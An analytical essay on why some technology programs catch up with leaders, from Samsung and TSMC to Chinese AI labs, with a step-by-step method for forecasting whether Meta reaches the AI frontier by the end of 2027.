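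South Korea bought few memory chips in the early 1980s, so Samsung had to sell to foreign computer makers that could compare its chips with Japanese ones. When prices collapsed in 1985, Samsung sold chips below cost, and the rest of the Samsung group covered the losses. This looks a lot like the soft budget constraint of a Soviet plant, except that Samsung's customers could still refuse a bad chip. Samsung was also lucky that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan pushed memory prices back up.

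TSMC took longer to catch up. Taiwan's government licensed an old process from the American company RCA in 1976 and sent dozens of engineers to learn it. When Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, the government supplied about half the capital, and the Dutch company Philips supplied just over a quarter and provided technology. TSMC started about two generations behind the leaders. It had roughly caught up by about 2000 and moved clearly ahead of Intel only in 2018.

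TSMC made chips for other companies and had no products of its own, so it could not hide poor manufacturing from its customers, who knew how many of their chips worked. Before Intel placed orders with TSMC in the late 1980s, Intel's engineers listed more than 200 problems at the plant that TSMC had to fix.

Other companies did much the same things and failed. Several Taiwanese memory makers licensed foreign designs, made chips in volume and exported most of them. They lost heavily after 2008, and none became a leader. They had the same government as TSMC and many of Samsung's advantages, so export markets and licenses can't be enough to catch up. Samsung's willingness to keep investing through losses may have mattered more, but the same decision would now look reckless if the company had gone bankrupt.

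### One ministry, two projects

From 1976 to 1980, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought together five rivals, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, to develop the technology for denser chips. The project cost about 70 billion yen, of which the government paid around 40%. By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies sold most of the world's memory chips.

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project to build computers that reasoned with logical rules. It spent about 54 billion yen over ten years. The researchers built fast parallel machines for logic programs, but hardly anyone bought them, and ordinary computers improved so quickly that special hardware lost most of its advantage.

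Both projects came from the same ministry, so the state's general administrative capacity can't explain their opposite results. Their aims were very different. In the chip project, the companies knew roughly which chips they would need next, worked on shared problems such as lithography and silicon crystals, and did most of the research in their own laboratories. They then competed to sell the results. The Fifth Generation project had no comparable customers for its research. For a decade, it pursued one approach to AI that no leader had shown to work.

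Both results are debatable. The chipmakers were investing heavily anyway and might have won without the ministry. The Fifth Generation project trained researchers and came close to some of its speed targets, so it was a better research program than a commercial one. Still, the contrast suggests that a state that is good at catching up may be much worse at choosing a new direction afterward.

### How far behind the Chinese labs are

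Chinese AI developers are the closest current parallel to Samsung. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier on its index by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

How far DeepSeek lags the frontier depends on who chooses the tests. CAISI (2026), the American government's center for testing AI models, put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind in April. On the tests DeepSeek itself reported, the lag was about two months. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, and two of them used material that developers could not have trained on. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

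CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar lag. It put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). In most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 then seemed to nearly close the gap. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, noted that it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index a day after its announcement in July. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a much larger gap in hacking. In a test of exploiting 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps, against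 28.5 for the leaders. The agencies tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference.

### Chips, execution or borrowed answers

American export controls have limited China's supply of advanced chips since 2022, and a shortage of compute could explain most of the remaining lag. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that DeepSeek trained its model with 6.6 times less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-5. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, they would cut it by a factor of 10^(8/12), or about 4.6, in eight months, which is slightly less than DeepSeek achieved.

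The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Epoch AI's range for the pace of progress allows anything from 1.6 to 14 times. But nothing here suggests that DeepSeek gets less out of its compute than the leaders do. Its failed training run on Huawei's chips was partly a failure of execution, but DeepSeek would have had much less reason to try them if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

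The lead among Chinese labs has changed hands. We would also expect a more stable order if weak execution were holding some of them back. CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek's V4 ranked first among Chinese models in CAISI's tests in April 2026, and Moonshot was ahead again by July. These are only three releases, and CAISI did not test every rival.

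Efficient training may also depend heavily on the leaders' work. Chinese labs read published research and can train their models on answers from stronger ones, a technique called distillation. Distillation shortens the lag, but the follower still has to wait for the leader's next release, as the Soviets did when they copied IBM's computers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Leading models refuse many requests to write attacks, so a rival would have few good examples to train on. Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking than into ordinary programming.

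*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One unnamed source attributed the delay partly to American companies' better safeguards against distillation. A company with a late model has reasons to blame its rivals, but this excuse is unflattering because it implies that Z.ai depended on the outputs of their models.

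For the best two or three Chinese labs, chip controls and training on other models' answers together seem to explain the lag better than weak execution does. Many other Chinese labs have fallen out of the race, so looking only at DeepSeek and Moonshot is another case of selection on the outcome.

### A new American rule as a test

An externally imposed change in one input can help separate these explanations. Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centers. On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls through remote access (BIS 2026).

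Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centers. That is about 760 H100s, which at 40% of their peak speed could perform about 5 × 10^24 operations in six months. This is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking and half its estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

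Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely, according to The Business Times' sources. Longer gaps would leave it further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. For example, a model might be five months behind at release and fall another month behind every month until the next one. The lab would then average eight months behind with releases every six months, and 11 with releases once a year.

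The explanations predict different results for 2027.

| Main cause of the lag | What should happen after the rule |
|---|---|
| Chip controls | Labs that rented overseas fall further behind than labs with enough chips at home |
| Dependence on leaders' outputs | Labs fall behind when American companies tighten safeguards, wherever their chips are |
| Weak execution | Labs with similar compute get very different results, and a lab that keeps its chips still misses dates |

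A forecaster can also estimate the size of the effect. At tenfold progress a year, a lab that loses half its training compute but keeps improving its methods as fast as before should fall back by 12 × log₁₀2, or about 3.6 months. A much larger fall would suggest that the lab had also lost experiments or its access to other models' answers.

The test will be hard to interpret because American companies are tightening their safeguards at the same time, and labs may have trained models in advance or may get licenses. BIS (2026) also loosened policy in January, when it ended its presumption against exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began to review applications case by case. GLM-5.5 was already due in November, so a rule that took effect on the 19th can explain later delays to it but not the original one.

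### What the successes had in common

The programs that caught up tended to share four conditions, but each was also present in at least one program that did badly.

| Condition | Success that had it | Failure that also had it |
|---|---|---|
| A stable target | The Soviet bomb, copied from a working design | Iraq's bomb project |
| Outside tests of quality | TSMC, whose plant Intel inspected | Meta's Llama 4, which anyone could test |
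| Repeated production | Samsung's memory chips | Taiwan's memory makers |
| Leaders able to stop bad work | Samsung, which dropped one of two cell designs | South Korea's AI contest, which removed its highest-scoring team |

None of the four is enough, and some programs succeeded without one of them. China needed only a single working device for its first test, so it had little chance to learn from repeated production. Samsung's owners kept paying for a business that lost money for years. People with the power to stop bad work can also misjudge and stop good work, as Google's executives did when they held back a promising chatbot.

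Outside tests have the best record. Their results are clear, such as whether a bomb explodes or whether a customer's computer works with the chips inside it. Kampani argues that political leaders usually lack the expertise to judge their own scientists. Outside tests partly make up for that. They didn't keep Llama 4 from doing poorly, but its scores were public within weeks, and Meta had a much better model a year later. Iraq's scientists worked for years without producing anything an outsider could have tested.

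A follower loses its stable target as it catches up. A lab eight months behind knows that a better model is possible and can often find out roughly how the leader built it, but once it draws level it has to choose its own direction. Samsung's transition was unusually easy because everyone in the memory business knew that the next chip would hold four times as much. DeepSeek and Moonshot will have no such guide if they reach the frontier, and their record as followers is weak evidence of how well they would choose.

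## How to put execution capacity into a forecast

Execution clearly mattered at Samsung, at Google and in Soviet computing, but none of these cases gives a forecaster a number to use. Published forecasts don't help much either. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration, which means checking whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster therefore has to rely on judgment, and should write each judgment down in a form that can be scored later. One way to do this has five steps:

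1. Define the event and the date.
2. Choose a reference class, a set of similar past cases.
3. Turn the share of successes in that class into a base rate.
4. Check whether the program's compute and money pass the minimum it needs.
5. Adjust the odds for signs of good or bad execution, using likelihood ratios.

The example here is whether Meta will be within six months of the leader at the end of 2027.

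### Define the event and the date

The forecast "Meta catches up" is too vague to score, partly because Meta looked much closer to the leaders on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index than on version 5. Artificial Analysis introduced a Progress Index with version 5 that puts models from different years on one scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used it to measure how many days models lag behind publicly available proprietary models.

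On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's new model Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on November 4. A model's lag grows by a day every day until its developer releases something better, so Ergo will pass the six-month limit on about December 9 even if nothing goes wrong at Amazon.

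The release schedule can therefore decide the outcome. A developer whose models are always three months behind at release would be within the limit only half the time if it released one every six months, but all the time if it released one every two months. Meta released four models between April and October 2026, so infrequent releases alone should not make it fail.

A loose definition can also let a narrow result count as a success. In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, forecast that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on "a major leaderboard". State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts this forecast as correct because Kimi K3 came first on Arena's ranking for web development in July 2026, though it notes that Kimi K3 did not lead overall.

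A forecaster can leave little room for dispute by counting Meta as having reached the frontier if, on December 31, 2027, its best public model has a higher Progress Index score than any rival's public model had before July 1 of that year. The forecaster should also name a substitute, such as Epoch AI's index, in case Artificial Analysis stops publishing the Progress Index.

### Choose a reference class and set a base rate

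One possible class is the well-funded challengers of 2025. That year, Gil's *AI Market Clarity* listed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI as the core developers of language models. It also mentioned two start-ups led by prominent researchers, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines Lab, that might still compete.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't belong in a class of challengers. Microsoft mostly backed OpenAI, and Meta's result is too disputed to count. Of the remaining four (xAI, Mistral, Thinking Machines and SSI), only xAI came within six months of the leader by late 2026, and the evidence for that is a model from August. Mistral's best model scored 26 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Thinking Machines' two best models scored 25 and 26 in October and that SSI had released no model.

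One success in four is 25%. With so few cases, it is safer to move the estimate toward 50%, and a common rule does this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

(1 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 33%

That is close to the three-in-ten success rate of nuclear weapons projects that began after 1970. A probability of 33% corresponds to odds of 0.33/0.67, or about 0.5.

### Check the minimum inputs

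Good execution can't rescue a program that has far too little compute or money. A simple formula takes this into account:

P(success) = P(inputs are sufficient) × P(success if they are)

Suppose a well-run program with enough inputs has an 80% chance of reaching the frontier and a badly run one has a 40% chance. If the inputs are 95% likely to be sufficient, the overall chances are 76% and 38%, so execution matters a great deal. If the inputs are only 10% likely to be sufficient, the chances fall to 8% and 4%, and a forecaster gains little by studying the management.

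Meta passes this test for now. Its AI lab had roughly a million H100s' worth of compute at the end of 2025, enough to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models in a few days each. But the minimum keeps rising. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the leading company's compute would grow by a factor of 3.4 each year through 2027. A challenger that began level with the leader and stopped buying chips would have 29% of the leader's compute after one year. Meta is still building data centers, so the example treats its inputs as sufficient and leaves this factor out.

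### Adjust for execution

The table uses three facts about Meta that were known by November 2026. The percentages are judgments about what share of programs of each kind would show the same sign at this stage. They do not come from a data set.

| Indicator | Programs that will succeed | Programs that will fail | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went from reorganization to a competitive model within 16 months | 60% | 30% | 2.0 |
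| Kept the same leader throughout | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |
| Lost ground when the tests changed | 30% | 50% | 0.6 |

Speed gets the highest ratio because it reflects several abilities and because Meta's models also have outside scores. Keeping the same leader is weaker evidence, since a company can also keep a bad leader too long. The fall on version 5 counts against Meta because it may mean Meta trained its models too narrowly for the older tests.

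Multiplying the ratios gives 2.0 × 1.4 × 0.6 = 1.68. That would be correct if the indicators were independent, but companies seldom replace a leader who is delivering quickly, so the first two partly measure the same thing. A forecaster can allow for this by raising the product to a power:

combined ratio = (product of the ratios)^(1 / (1 + (n − 1)r))

Here n is the number of indicators and r is the average correlation between them, measured separately among programs that succeed and programs that fail. The formula is exact if the indicators follow bell curves, are equally strong and are all equally correlated, and approximate otherwise. If r is 0.5, which is another judgment, the power for three indicators is 1/2, and the combined ratio is the square root of 1.68, or 1.30.

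The odds rise from 0.5 to 0.65, and 0.65/1.65 gives a probability of 39%. Without the correction for correlation it would have been 46%.

### Repeat with another reference class

Meta may belong with the developers that were already near the frontier. In December 2024 Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2025* named five "finalists" that had matched GPT-4 or come close: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A year later, all of them were within six months of the leader except Meta, which had released nothing better than Llama 4.

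This class includes Meta because leaving out the only dropout would make the group look safer than it was. The same rule gives a base rate of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%, and odds of 2.5. Multiplying by 1.30 raises the odds to 3.24 and the probability to 76%.

The next table shows how the answer changes with more or less generous ratios, all corrected for correlation in the same way.

| Ratios for speed, leadership and new tests | Starting from the challengers of 2025 | Starting from Sequoia's finalists |
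|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 33% | 71% |
| Unfavourable: 1.5, 1.1, 0.4 | 29% | 67% |
| As judged above: 2.0, 1.4, 0.6 | 39% | 76% |
| Favourable: 3.0, 1.4, 0.9 | 49% | 83% |

Changing the reference class moves the forecast by 34 to 38 percentage points, while going from a harsh to a generous reading of Meta's execution moves it by only 16 to 20. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend more of it finding the right reference class than interpreting the latest resignation.

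Sequoia's finalists are probably the better comparison for Meta. Muse Wonder scored only two points below Kimi K3.1 Pro on version 5, and Kimi was about three months behind the leader in early December, so Meta is probably within six months as well. Mistral, SSI and Thinking Machines were not among the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025, so some of them may have failed because they lacked inputs that Meta has.

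But if the forecaster chooses this class because Meta has come close to the frontier, that choice already partly accounts for how quickly Meta got there. Cutting that ratio from 2.0 to 1.3 lowers the answer from 76% to 72%. Giving two-thirds of the weight to the 72% and one-third to the 39% produces a forecast of about 61%.

Both classes come from years when AI did less of the leaders' research. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI has led some people to expect AI to train its own successors as early as the summer of 2027. If the leaders pull away, past base rates will be too high for every challenger. This is a reason to forecast somewhat less than 61%, perhaps 55%, though a follower can also use AI to speed up its research.

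### When execution should count for more or less

Execution deserves more weight when every serious competitor has plenty of inputs. For example, Meta had hundreds of thousands of chips and still released a weak model, Llama 4. Execution also matters more when a task has many steps that all have to work, as in chipmaking, because small differences in reliability multiply.

Execution capacity also matters more when the frontier moves faster. The best score on Epoch AI's index has grown almost twice as fast since 2024 as it did before, so a team that takes a year to carry out a plan will end up much further behind the frontier than it would have in 2023, even if it does everything it planned.

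Execution matters less when inputs are below the minimum needed to reach the frontier. The South Korean teams had about a thousand chips each, and no plausible improvement in management would have let them catch up with a leader that had hundreds of times as much compute.

Execution capacity also matters less when the methods are public, because a mediocre organization can copy the choices of a good one. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the closed frontier on average since January 2026. Anyone can study and adapt these models, which limits how far a competent follower should fall behind. A follower still needs good execution to reach the frontier.

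If a company can license another company's model, its own skill at building models is weak evidence of whether its customers will get a good product. Apple licensed Gemini for Siri but still needed to make the model work with people's phones, so a forecaster should look at Apple's record in integrating products rather than its record in training models. Licensing Gemini doesn't help if the question is whether Apple's own model will reach the frontier.

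A forecaster can give execution more weight in the calculation by using ratios further from 1. It would be unwise to let all the execution evidence together multiply or divide the odds by more than about three. A factor of three moves a 50% forecast to 75% or 25%. That limit is also a judgment, but it seems reasonable because measured management practices explain only about a fifth of the productivity gap between factories, and outsiders know much less about AI labs than the Census Bureau knows about factories.

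### Compute first or organization first

Forecasters who start with compute have a strong argument. Chips are countable, companies order them years ahead, and only a few organizations can afford enough of them. Sarma and colleagues accept that trends in compute have predictive value. Gil similarly argues that scale requires capital "now entering the many billions", so few new companies will be able to compete unless someone makes a breakthrough that doesn't spread quickly. Gil invests in AI companies, but the evidence so far supports him. The three leaders of late 2026 were all among the five developers with the most compute a year earlier.

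A forecast based on compute alone would be much less favourable to Meta. Dean assumed that OpenAI would lead and projected that it would use 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027, compared with 6% for Meta's frontier work. In the model in which a lab that is half as effective needs 4.7 times the compute, progress is proportional to compute to the power 0.45. With 30% of the leader's compute and equally good staff, Meta would progress at 0.3^0.45, or 58%, of the leader's pace. It would fall about five months further behind in a year, so a three-month lag would grow to eight months.

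This calculation probably understates Meta's prospects. It ignores what a follower saves by copying, and Moonshot has stayed slightly ahead of Meta with far less compute. Dean's figure for Meta is low partly because he expected its open models to earn too little to justify building as fast as its rivals.

People who consider talent or organization most important point out that the finalists of 2024 all had money and chips but did not do equally well. In 2025 Sequoia Capital argued that compute was becoming abundant, so the scarce resource was people who could find new methods. It named SSI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek as newcomers that said talent was their main advantage. By late 2026, none of the three had reached the frontier. DeepSeek came closest, and it was the only one that already had a strong series of models in 2025. Talent without an organization that ships models seems to help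 less than Sequoia expected, at least in the first year or two.

Sequoia also wrote in 2024 that researchers moved so freely between labs that "few trade secrets remain". If so, differences in know-how should disappear quickly, and compute should then decide who leads. Meta's rebuilding with people from other labs partly supports this. But if every lab has the same know-how, it is hard to explain why Anthropic, which Sequoia singled out for its talent, leads with less compute than OpenAI or Google.

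The two positions are compatible if compute determines which labs can compete and execution helps determine how well they do. The procedure therefore sets a minimum for inputs and then adjusts the probability for execution. As the calculation for Meta shows, the weakness of this compromise is that a lab can meet the minimum but still have so much less compute than the leader that it falls behind. In that case, the forecaster should lower the probability before considering execution.

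### How past forecasts turned out

The clearest failed forecast about execution is the State of AI Report's 2024 prediction that strong results from Apple's research would speed up the move toward AI that runs on personal devices. Such AI did gain ground in 2025, but mainly because of small open-weight models and better chips from across the industry. State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* attributes the error to having "inferred product velocity from research output." It adds that Apple has usually succeeded by adopting technology late and integrating it well, so the forecast also failed to account for the company's history.

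The mistake was to treat good papers as strong evidence that a launch would succeed. Many companies publish good papers, including some that can't turn them into products, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and the papers should barely have changed the odds.

The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a 57% success rate if a partial hit counts as half, which is not a poor result because many of the events it predicts are unusual. The report attributes its misses more to bad timing than to getting the direction wrong.

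Its forecasts about particular companies did worse. Eight of the 69 named a company that would achieve a technical result. Three were hits, one was a partial hit and four were misses, which is 44% if the partial hit counts as half. All three hits were about DeepMind, which had already produced several such results, and the forecasts about Facebook, Anthropic and Apple all missed. Eight forecasts are very few, but they suggest that a record of similar achievements is better evidence than promise. The Anthropic miss also shows that a company can miss a short deadline and still succeed later. In 2021 the report predicted that Anthropic would become a "third pole" of research within a year. It graded this a miss in 2022, and Anthropic now leads the field.

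Sequoia's list of finalists, reported in Entrepreneur India's *2025 to Test AI Ideas for Viability* (December 11, 2024), has held up fairly well. Sequoia assigned each company a particular strength.

| Finalist | Strength, December 2024 | Standing, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Talent | First on the Artificial Analysis index |
| OpenAI | Brand | Second |
| Google | Making everything from chips to models | Third |
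| Meta | Open source | 44 on version 5 in November, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 |
| xAI | Building data centers | About two months behind in August, no version 5 score |

Sequoia said that Inflection, Adept and Character had dropped out of the race, and none of the three has returned. The main omission from Sequoia's list was China. DeepSeek released R1 the following month, and Moonshot now scores higher than Meta. The list is a weak test of Sequoia's judgment, because Sequoia mostly named companies that were already ahead and had invested in OpenAI and xAI.

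*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described a leading American company with rivals three to nine months behind it and the best Chinese lab about six months behind in early 2026. This was a good guess about most followers. In spring 2026 Meta was four months behind, Moonshot five and xAI about eight. But the scenario kept one company in front, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have taken turns leading.

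Dean's compute projections for the scenario were closer on how many chips the leader would have than on how it would use them. He expected OpenAI to use an average of a million H100s' worth of chips in 2025, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million at the end of that year. He expected xAI to have about 1.5 million by then, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate. He also projected that the leader would finish a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations in February 2026. Anthropic trained most of its Claude models that year with less than a fortieth of that compute, although its strongest models may have used more.

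Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who also started from compute, has a similar record. He published an essay of predictions in June 2024. Dubach (2026) finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that most of his forecasts about technology and energy, such as the gains from letting models think for longer and the shortage of electricity, had come true or were on track by May 2026. Most of the political changes he expected had not happened. The United States had not merged its AI labs into a national project, and it had loosened export controls where he expected it to tighten them. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later. So far, trends in inputs have been easier to predict than the decisions of institutions, and what a lab chooses to build is also an institutional decision.

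Simple trend lines have also failed. On June 22, 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a line through the shrinking gap between open and closed models and found that the gap would reach zero on December 3. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin had doubted the line himself, because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka used a different index, but compared with that measurement, a forecast that the average would stay the same would have been off by less than two months, while the trend line was off by three.

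### What prediction markets got right and wrong

Prediction markets let people bet on future events, and the prices can be read as probabilities. In *Prediction markets*, Kubinec followed a market on the site Kalshi about which company would have the best model at the end of 2025. Bettors favoured OpenAI when the market opened in November 2024. They gave xAI a 35% chance for two weeks in March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, and then moved gradually toward Google. Google's chances passed 91% only after it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Bettors already favoured Google before that release, so they were not merely reacting to it.

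At the end of 2025, bettors on another site, Polymarket, gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic first on Arena that month, with Google third, nine points behind. If that order held when the market closed, the forecast's Brier score is 0.74², or 0.55. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, so lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

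These markets cover a much narrower question than whether a company is close to the frontier. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* describes one that goes to the company with the top Arena score at noon on a single day, with ties broken alphabetically. A lead of a few points in these preference scores is partly luck, and moving a release by a week can decide whether a company wins.

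A prediction market may also have few bettors. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* gave Anthropic 67% and Google 15% around the middle of the year, with less than $12,000 traded. Kubinec warns that many bettors have no special knowledge, and he was troubled that they gave Anthropic a 36% chance of being bought by another company by the end of 2026. Anthropic instead went public at a value of more than a trillion dollars.

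Prediction markets inside companies could be more useful for judging execution. Kubinec cites a report that Google and Anthropic let employees bet play money on when teams will finish their projects. Those employees know which teams are in trouble, but outsiders can't see the prices.

### Judgments that follow the headlines

People may call an organization well run simply because it has just released a good model. For example, bettors' estimate of the chance that a Chinese model would take first place rose above 40% after DeepSeek released R1, then fell to about 2% by the end of 2025. Part of the fall was reasonable, because a deadline was getting closer or rivals had improved. But Chinese labs did not become twenty times worse at their work in a year, and the 40% looks like a reaction to one impressive release.

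Writing down the indicators beforehand reduces this problem, provided the forecaster changes the indicators' ratios only on dates fixed in advance. Using indicators that are at least partly independent of the latest score, such as a missed deadline, also helps.

The best way to check an execution adjustment is to make two forecasts for every question, one with the adjustment and one without, and compare their Brier scores. Suppose the base rate is 50%, the adjusted forecast is 60%, and 60% is correct. The adjusted forecast will score 0.24 on average and the unadjusted one 0.25. Because luck affects individual results so much, a forecaster would need nearly 400 independent questions to be reasonably sure of the difference. If the adjusted forecast were 75% and that were correct, about 50 questions would be enough. The State of AI Report took eight years to grade 69 forecasts, and most were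 not about execution. For now, nobody can show from scores alone that small adjustments for execution improve forecasts of the AI race.

### Leaders that change faster than organizations

The lead in AI changes every few months, much faster than an organization's habits, which change over years. By Globaia's count, the record on Epoch AI's index has passed from one lab to another 12 times since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis listed six labs with a model above 50 on its index, and Google was not among them. By October, Google had the top model. Google's execution can hardly have gone from poor to the best in the world in three months, so something else must explain much of the ranking.

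Which of the leading labs is first on a particular day depends largely on release dates, because whoever released last has an advantage. Execution is therefore a poor guide to who will be first on that day, but a better guide to which labs will stay within six months of the lead, because that group changes more slowly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each held the lead at different times, while Mistral and most other developers stayed behind.

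Some changes are too large for timing to explain. By Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the leader in July 2024. Meta was seven to ten months behind with Llama 4 the next spring, and about three months behind by September 2026. xAI moved even faster. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 scored 23 points higher than Grok 4.3, released only that spring. Both companies had replaced people, bought other firms or rebuilt their software in between, so an organization's ability to execute can change within a year or so.

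Evidence of poor execution should therefore lose weight over time, especially if the company has the money to start again. A forecaster might use the full ratios for an outcome one year away and their square roots for an outcome two years away, which would reduce a ratio of 2.0 to 1.4. A reorganization is a good reason to discard the old evidence early, but not a reason to assume the new team will be better. In October 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) described how new releases from Meta and the start-up Reflection had roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open-weight models in a week. Less than two months later, Amazon's Ergo had taken the American lead from Meta.
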